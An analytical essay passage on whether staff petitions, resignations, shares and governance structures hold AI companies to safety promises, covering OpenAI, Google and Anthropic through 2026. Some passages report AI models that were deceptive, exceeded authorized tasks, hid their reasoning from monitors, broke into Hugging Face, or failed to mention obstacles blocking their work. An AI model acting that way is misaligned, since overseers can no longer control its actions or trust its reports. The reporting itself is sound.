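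The comparison with OpenAI casts doubt on how much the staff letters achieved. Employees objected at both Google and OpenAI, and both companies signed. But only OpenAI also faced a large public backlash, and it is the only one known to have tightened its terms in response. This suggests that users and critics mattered more than the petition, though two cases can't settle the question and the timing differed. By April the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that everyone else had agreed and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

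Google's employees also had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that after Maven the company closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organize. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal. Belfield's explanation for the earlier success may still be right. The best AI researchers remain scarce, but executives can't tell from a petition by 1,000 Google employees how many of those researchers would leave.

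### Former employees with the law on their side

Former employees can't threaten to resign, but they can appeal to officials with legal power. In December 2024 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the plan, which they called a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission (Goldman 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Attorneys general supervise charities in their states, so those of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to block the change.

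Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation whose directors the nonprofit appoints. The attorneys general secured safety conditions before allowing the change. The critics didn't win everything, since OpenAI also removed the old cap on investors' returns.

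The letter probably deserves a small part of the credit. OpenAI was already in discussions with the attorneys general, Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring, and other groups were campaigning against it. But the former employees had first-hand knowledge of how the company worked, and the officials they wrote to could act on it. The result should also be harder to undo than most, because OpenAI can't revise its commitments to two attorneys general as easily as Anthropic revised its pause pledge.

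| Petition | Demand | Response | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Changed practice: Google let the contract lapse and made its weapons pledge | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| Former OpenAI staff and other experts, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | Changed practice: OpenAI revised its plan | The nonprofit appoints the directors under the October 2025 structure |
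| OpenAI and Google staff, February 2026 | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Stated concession by OpenAI, which signed and then tightened its surveillance clause | Both companies allow the Pentagon all lawful uses, with OpenAI's terms apparently stricter |
| Google staff, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | No concession | No known change to the deal |

### A model that OpenAI shelved without a petition

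In September 2026 OpenAI gave up far more than it had over the Pentagon contract, and no known petition had asked it to. It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

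The employees who ran those tests didn't need hundreds of signatures, because OpenAI's release process already required it to consider their results and they had evidence about one particular model. A failed test can reach executives before a launch, while a petition usually reaches them after they have decided, as Google's did in April. But executives also set the standard, and they can weaken this arrangement by lowering it.

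Safety may not have been the only reason. Customers would have little use for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have been very damaging.

The gap ended in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI had enforced its standard once, when that meant a short delay, and nobody yet knows whether it would do so if the delay were a year.

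### Doubts about models the public hasn't seen

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her Axios article of 24 November drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

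Mills's sources made no joint demand, so this was not a petition. Two dozen people also can't show what share of several thousand employees agrees with them, and some of those she interviewed about whether to keep training didn't work at either company. Still, employees with direct knowledge told her they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, a more hostile message than the one in "Pacing the Frontier" four months earlier.

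OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company promised to withhold the models its staff were worried about.

Some of the people Mills spoke to favored keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in supports this, since it had never been released. Withholding a model would also give outsiders less to react to, so the company's own staff would be almost the only people able to object. Critics of Google and OpenAI could at least read parts of the companies' Pentagon contracts, but users can't cancel a subscription over a model they don't know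 exists.

Six days after the report, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next model. This was a change in practice, close to what some of the worried employees wanted. But the company had already been delaying work for security reasons, and its executives may have had the same doubts as its staff.

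## Whether resignations cost a company anything

Executives can ignore a petition if they think losing the people who signed it would do the company little harm. A resignation can affect a company in four ways. The company has to replace the employee's skills. Outsiders get a warning, and some may stop buying its products or applying for its jobs. A rival grows stronger if the employee joins or founds it. The company also loses an internal critic, which its executives may welcome.

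In the rough formula for when a promise holds, a departure costs the company less when the person leaving is a critic, and the company can even gain from it. Suppose a safety researcher's objections delay launches by two weeks a year, and each week of delay costs the company $5 million. If she resigns and the company spends $3 million on replacing her with somebody more compliant, it is $7 million better off in the first year. These figures are invented, but the problem is real because safety researchers have the most reason to resign over safety, and their departures may speed up launches, whereas losing a researcher who makes models more capable delays them.

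### The resignations that created Anthropic

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. They started Anthropic the following year. At OpenAI they had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that they left because they held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that developers also needed something else, by which he meant safety.

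In the 2020 resignations, OpenAI lost some of the people who best understood how to build its main product, but it released ChatGPT without them about two years later. The resignations also gave the public little warning, since few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI at the time.

Resignations from OpenAI created a very strong rival, Anthropic, but people disagree about whether that rival disciplined OpenAI or only made it move faster. The argument that it disciplined OpenAI rests on Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copied Anthropic's safety work. Critics can also compare a company with a careful rival, as they did with Anthropic when OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract.

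The case against resignations as a check on AI companies begins with the number of companies that insiders have founded in the belief that they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their competitors. In a profile of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, TIME counted his new company, Safe Superintelligence, as at least the third, after OpenAI and Anthropic. TIME observed that the race had so far only accelerated with each new entrant. Anthropic released five major models in the year to February 2026, about one every ten weeks, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

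The acceleration might have happened anyway. Google and Meta were both capable of racing OpenAI, and investors would have found other companies to fund. But Anthropic sells to many of the same customers as OpenAI and recruits the same researchers, so it very likely added some pressure. Anthropic is also the most obvious candidate so far for the safety-conscious rival that OpenAI promised in its charter to help, yet OpenAI has competed with it throughout. OpenAI could answer that nobody was close enough to AGI to trigger the promise.

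Anthropic's founding probably led OpenAI to do and publish more safety research, while leaving it less time before each release. Anyone who thinks speed is the main danger would consider this worse overall.

The resignations may also have changed who was left at OpenAI. Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, he said that many more people at OpenAI were there "just for money" or had not really thought about the stakes. A much larger share of Anthropic's staff than of OpenAI's signed the July 2026 letter, which fits his account. If the most worried staff left OpenAI, that would resemble Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railway, which lost the customers most likely to complain. But Anthropic may also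 make people more worried after they join, so the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI's critics all moved there.

### What became of the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", and Lazzaro reported that OpenAI never provided the promised resources.

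The promise contained a number, which made it easier to check than most safety promises, but only insiders could see how many chips the team was getting. The people with the best claim to those chips left. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, so no team was left to demand the missing chips. A company that wanted the computing power for its products would have benefited from this.

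Leike's move strengthened Anthropic. Sutskever left to found another competitor, Safe Superintelligence, though he intended to keep it out of the market so that it would not become "stuck in a competitive rat race".

OpenAI did respond to the public embarrassment. Before the end of May 2024, its board formed a safety and security committee that included Altman. In September, Altman left and OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a release. This change in practice is more useful than what most petitions have achieved. The resignations weren't the only cause, because former employees were also attacking OpenAI in May over contracts that silenced people who left.

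In 2024, OpenAI also created a smaller group, the mission alignment team, to keep AGI true to the company's founding purpose. The team had seven members when OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, according to Tech Brew. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became the company's chief futurist. The power to delay releases has outlasted both teams, perhaps because it belongs to a board committee and doesn't depend on particular researchers staying.

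### A week of departures in February 2026

Several well-known people left AI companies in the same week as the mission alignment team came to an end. Tech Brew described them together as evidence of an ethical problem, but their reasons differed:

| Who left | Reason given | What the company did that month |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, safety researcher at Anthropic | Several "interconnected crises", including but not limited to AI, and pressure to set aside what matters most | Dropped its pledge to pause development |
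| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Dissolved the mission alignment team |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of xAI | No safety complaint in their friendly farewells | Agreed to provide models for classified military work |

Sharma's complaint came closest to being about safety promises, but his two-page letter was mostly about the state of the world and his own conscience. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Anthropic dropped its pause pledge 15 days after he resigned. There is no evidence that he left because he knew it would, or that Anthropic would have kept the pledge if he had stayed. His departure did leave Anthropic with one fewer safety researcher to argue for the pledge.

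Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that she expected OpenAI to break its promises to label ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, because advertising "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Users had told ChatGPT things they would tell few people, and she was concerned about privacy and manipulation more than catastrophe. But her reasoning applies equally well to a promise to pause. She resigned over a breach that she predicted. A company would find it hard to win back someone who leaves for that reason, because it could hardly prove that it would still keep its promises in five years.

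The departures probably hurt xAI the most. After Wu and Ba left, half of its founders had gone, although Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Neither Wu nor Ba asked for safer behavior, so even if losing them hurt xAI badly, its executives had no reason to conclude that they should be more careful. None of the three companies is known to have changed a safety practice because of that week's departures.

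### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday, 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dated the announcement to Monday, apparently by mistake. The Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) and a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, both give Tuesday.

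Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Booth pointed out that most of the prominent researchers who had left with public warnings had worked on safety. Coxon had instead helped build the abilities he now feared, and said he regretted it.

He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He rejected that argument, on which Amodei and his colleagues had founded Anthropic.

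Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it eventually would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work real but inadequate, and thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Booth that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors.

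This limits what we can learn from his case about stated values. A company can keep every promise and still lose an employee who believed in it, if he decides the promises are too weak.

Coxon also gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have vested. His own account to Axios puts his start in about May, though the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a claim that he joined only in July. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could still profit from the industry. But he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's models, so outsiders could take his warning more seriously.

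### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behavior but had no reliable way to align them.

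Their agreement made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as someone with a grudge or too little experience. It also showed that senior employees could publicly say alarming things about Anthropic's work while still working there. Speaking out this way required them to give up far less than resigning would have, though Coxon's resignation gave them the occasion to do it.

Hubinger's estimate was less new than many readers assumed. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. People without access to unreleased models had therefore reached similar numbers four years earlier. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considered complete extinction too unlikely to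 be worth discussing, though he took AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

Hubinger and Marks also made staying look reasonable, since they understood the danger and still worked at Anthropic. Coxon explained his colleagues' decision to stay less flatteringly. He had talked to many of them before he left, and he told Booth that most saw significant risks but felt the race would happen anyway, and had decided to focus on making their own part as safe as they could. Hirschman described similar reasoning in people who stay to prevent something worse.

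### Why this warning spread

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's in February. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so fewer people read it, but the gap of about 28 to 1 between Coxon and Leike still needs explaining.

Coxon's warning drew an enormous response, though he hadn't said anything very new. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought people had simply become frightened enough to believe it. Lambert thought earlier warnings had failed to spread because people weren't yet receptive, which changed as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and AI solved famous problems in mathematics. paddo emphasized that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him, because companies had usually stayed silent when former employees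 issued such warnings. Gizmodo noted that Coxon had also given the story to the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspected that he had asked safety campaigners to spread it too, which is normal, but saw no sign that anybody expected so large a response.

All of these explanations are plausible. Much of Coxon's audience came from events he did not control, so the next researcher to resign might reach far fewer people, even with the same complaint and more evidence.

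Journalists complained particularly about the lack of evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon had named no dangerous project, shared no emails and proposed no law, which left the public anxious and regulators with nothing to act on. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company. The criticism is accurate but somewhat unfair, since Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners. Forlini also thought Coxon's vagueness might help other researchers speak up without feeling they had to prove a case.

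### Did the resignation change what the companies did?

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for a slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that mentioned both events in its first sentence. The next day, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

Earlier events make it doubtful that one caused the other. The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter both dated from July. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that by mid-August OpenAI had described a two-week pause in training. Just before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a post in favor of voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies.

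In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". He doesn't mention the resignation, but this proves little because he was unlikely to credit one that embarrassed him. However, both of his reasons predate Coxon's posts by at least two weeks.

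Anthropic's one immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received this access that month. This changed Anthropic's practice, but Coxon had asked for an agreement not to accelerate self-improvement, and had suggested that the companies might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

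There is even less evidence that the episode affected OpenAI. On 28 August the company had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model, and it told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned. Nothing suggests that it stopped. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, it cited the model's results in alignment tests.

Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, though, he had already proposed banning superintelligent models.

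Coxon's resignation probably brought forward, and made more public, a response that several other things were already producing. It may have affected when Amodei published his essay and how many people read it. Anthropic lost one pretraining researcher after four months, and he left the industry, so no rival gained from his departure. A month later, Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares.

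### How easily companies replace people

The best public figures on retention are from the venture capital firm SignalFire, whose *State of Talent Report* (2025) tracked how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. The figures predate nearly everything that happened in 2026, and Anthropic has grown so fast that few of its current employees have been there for two years. They suggest that a reputation for safety helps a company keep people, though interesting work and a rising share price also help.

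Forty resignations over a broken promise might not stand out from normal turnover. A company that keeps 80% of its people over two years loses about 11% a year. At a company of 2,500, the smaller of the published estimates for Anthropic, that is roughly 275 people a year, or 23 a month, so forty resignations would equal less than two months of normal turnover. Executives would notice if the forty were their best researchers and all left in the same week. If they left one by one over a year, each with a polite message, the company might never learn that they had a common reason.

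How much a departure harms a company depends greatly on who leaves. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but even a fraction of that sum would show how highly companies value a few individuals. Most positions have plenty of applicants. Applicants to Anthropic spend money on interview coaching, which Axios took as a sign that they expect high salaries and valuable shares. Employees drawn mainly by the money could supply the skills of somebody who leaves over safety without sharing that person's objection.

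Companies can also replace famous employees who resign by hiring other famous people. In May 2026 Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to work on pretraining, which was Coxon's field. According to Fortune (2026), his job was to start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research. He had already used an AI agent to run 700 experiments on its own, and it found 20 improvements that cut a larger model's training time by 11%.

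### If AI does more of the research

Karpathy's new job illustrates why some people expect employees to lose leverage. Hassabis's advice to researchers to vote with their feet assumed they were scarce. If AI agents can do much of their work, a company can let more of them leave. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic and the other major AI companies by June 2026.

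*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI therefore already devotes resources on the scale of a second salary to a typical researcher's AI use.

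These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give an agent, presumably ones it had some chance of completing, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who mostly monitors training runs has reason to worry about her bargaining position. The public has some reason to worry too, because a person monitoring a run may notice something that an agent would not report.

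The reply is that automation makes the remaining experts more valuable. Suppose a project has ten steps, and agents take over nine of them. If the one person who can do the tenth resigns, the agents have to wait, and the expensive computing power the company bought for them sits idle. Her departure holds up much more work than it would have when ten people each did one step. Lambert makes the related point that people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly underrate the human bottlenecks in building models and allocating resources.

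This reply is right about individuals but applies less well to the workforce as a whole. In the earlier invented example, forty departures at $10 million each cost the company $400 million. If automation left only four people who were both hard to replace and willing to leave, each departure would have to cost $100 million to have the same effect. That figure isn't absurd, given the bonuses Altman described. But a company can afford to pay four people very large sums to stay, and it can favor people who rarely object when it fills those positions. It could also draw on capable former researchers whom it no longer needs full time.

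Safety researchers might keep their leverage for longer than other employees. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use more powerful models to find ways to make later models safe. If that succeeds, the companies will need fewer people for this work too, but Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't currently have a plan that would achieve it. Even so, a shortage of people who can judge whether a model is safe gives those people leverage only if the company refuses to release models without their judgment. OpenAI's superalignment researchers were about as scarce as any in the world in 2024, and the company disbanded their team within days of losing its leaders.

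## Whether employees are loyal to the mission, the leaders or their shares

Six months before OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and the board gave in within two days. No other threat to quit an AI company has worked so well. But the employees were demanding that OpenAI bring back its chief executive, not that it keep a safety promise, and the directors they threatened were legally responsible for protecting the company's mission.

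Such a threat can enforce a promise or defeat it, depending on what the employees are loyal to. If a board dismisses a chief executive for breaking a safety pledge, staff who care most about the pledge should support the board, while those who care most about the chief executive should oppose it. Those who care most about their shares will judge the dismissal by its effect on the share price. If the chief executive is keeping the pledge and the board wants to drop it, the first two groups should both support the chief executive, and an outsider can't tell them apart.

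### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and OpenAI had warned investors that this mission came before profit. The independent directors held no shares in the business.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chairman and resigned the same day.

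Over the weekend, talks about bringing Altman back failed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the directors that employees might follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

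Many of them also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Fortune (2026) described the result as the removal of the safety-focused directors, followed eventually by the departure of prominent safety researchers. Investors had also pressed for Altman's return, so the staff were not solely responsible. But the directors had no duty to maximize investors' profits, and they could have resisted investors for longer than they could have run the lab without staff.

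### Did the staff save the mission or override it?

The first argument in the staff's defense is that the board asked 770 people to accept the sudden loss of their leader with only one sentence of explanation. According to the letter, the directors had also told the company's leadership that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true of a charity whose business had become dangerous, but it was alarming to tell people this without explaining the danger.

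Defenders of the staff can also argue that someone who cared only about OpenAI's mission could have signed the letter. If the researchers had all moved to Microsoft, they would have carried on much the same work at a company with no charitable board. A signer could have thought a nonprofit with a weakened board was better than one with no researchers.

On the other reading, the staff overrode the one body that could hold OpenAI to its charter. The charter's promises were useful only if somebody could act on them even when doing so would lose money, and the independent directors held no shares so that they could do this. When they acted, people who owned shares forced them out. The same Fortune article compared OpenAI's structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose parent company, Unilever, could not easily remove its independent board. OpenAI's directors were also hard to remove on paper, but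 they could not run the company without its staff.

Later inquiries supported both sides. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected their decision to destabilize the company, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That leaves open whether they were right to dismiss him. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

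Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in a podcast interview that May that Altman had withheld information from the board and had sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes more than once. This may reconcile the review with reports that safety was part of the reason for his firing. The directors could have worried that they couldn't supervise safety under a chief executive they didn't believe, even if they had no objection to any particular product. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

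Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that before the dismissal he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he acknowledged that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. Murati also signed the staff letter. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

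The staff had not seen the memo when they signed, so they can't have judged its evidence too weak. The directors bear much of the responsibility for that, since they could have published a summary of their reasons. But employees loyal to a mission should at least want to hear the directors' case before forcing them out, and few of the signers seem to have waited.

Nobody can tell from the letter itself why employees signed it. Altman's return was likely to save the share sale, please his admirers and preserve the nonprofit, so it suited nearly everyone. Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave less risky, because signers would keep their colleagues and their pay. Very few employees have backed demands aimed at safety. About 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, although that letter was vaguer and its organizers had a much larger workforce to reach.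 Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI's staff unite more easily behind a leader and a shared livelihood than behind a safety demand.

### How shares raise the price of objecting

Employees at AI companies usually receive part of their pay as shares that vest (become theirs) in installments over several years. Someone who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

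In a hypothetical case, an engineer holds $4 million in vested shares, and another $2 million will vest over the next two years. She learns that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. If she says so publicly, she expects the share price to fall 2% and thinks she has an even chance of losing her job.

| Her position | Loss from a lower share price | Expected loss of unvested shares | Total |
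|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks now | $120,000 | $980,000 | $1.1 million |
| Sells $3 million of vested shares, then speaks | $60,000 | $980,000 | $1.04 million |
| Waits two years, until everything has vested, then speaks | $120,000 | None | $120,000 |

Selling shares hardly changes how much she would lose by speaking, because most of the loss comes from shares she doesn't own yet. But once she has $3 million in the bank, she can lose $1 million without worrying about her mortgage. Waiting to speak until all her shares vest would cost her much less, but by then the skipped test will be two years old and the company will probably have given her new shares that vest even later. Resigning silently would cost her the full $2 million, so she loses nothing only if she stays in her job and keeps quiet.

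While a company is private, even vested shares are hard to turn into money. Employees depend on sales that the company organizes, such as the one in October 2025 in which OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Until the sale happens, they have a strong reason to avoid a scandal, as in November 2023. (OpenAI had a cruder method as well, since its exit papers threatened to take back vested shares from leavers who would not sign.)

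A flotation, in which a company first sells shares to the public, eventually frees employees from waiting for organized sales. But insiders usually have to sign a lockup agreement that stops them selling for a period afterwards, often 180 days. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, so a 180-day lockup would end in mid-May 2027, though companies often release some shares earlier. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the flotation, about 2% of the 1.127 billion sold in total at $83 each. Most of their wealth therefore still depended on the share price when trading began.

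Once employees can sell their shares freely, those who care about safety can more easily afford to resign over it. The same money also makes it easier for them to leave for any other reason, so the company might lose its best internal critics to early retirement.

Employees who own shares don't always have a financial reason to oppose caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay, so employees who wanted caution and those who wanted their shares to gain value had no reason to disagree at the time. They would be more likely to disagree over a long delay that investors disliked.

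### What a charitable pledge changes

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Each founder's holding is worth nearly $20 billion at the $83 offer price, so a founder who fulfilled the pledge would keep about $4 billion.

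A pledge to donate shares protects better against a founder's greed than against a founder's belief that the company's success does good. If a safety decision lowers the share price by 10%, a founder with $20 billion in shares loses $2 billion. If the founder has pledged 80% of those shares, the founder loses $400 million and the chosen causes lose $1.6 billion. The founder may mind the causes' loss as much as their own, and may find it easier to defend trying to avoid it. Paying for vaccines sounds like a better reason to skip a safety test than personal wealth does, even though the test is equally necessary in both cases.

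People can also keep influence over a company after giving away shares in it. Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, so a large amount of charitable funding now depends on Anthropic's commercial success.

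### Who controls Anthropic after its flotation

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its structure as "novel", which is fair. It has five kinds of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
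| F | A company formed by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' share was new in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so four people can control the outcome, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no part in it. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among the Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, Lichtenberg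 calculates, a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

This makes it harder for investors to force Anthropic to break a safety promise. It also prevents employees and other shareholders who want to enforce such a promise from outvoting united founders in an ordinary vote, however many Class A shares they buy.

Business partners such as Google can put pressure on Anthropic without having a vote on its decisions. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model and missed such a target, it could have a harder time getting money.

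Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's mission by having people with no financial interest in the company choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust now elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms.

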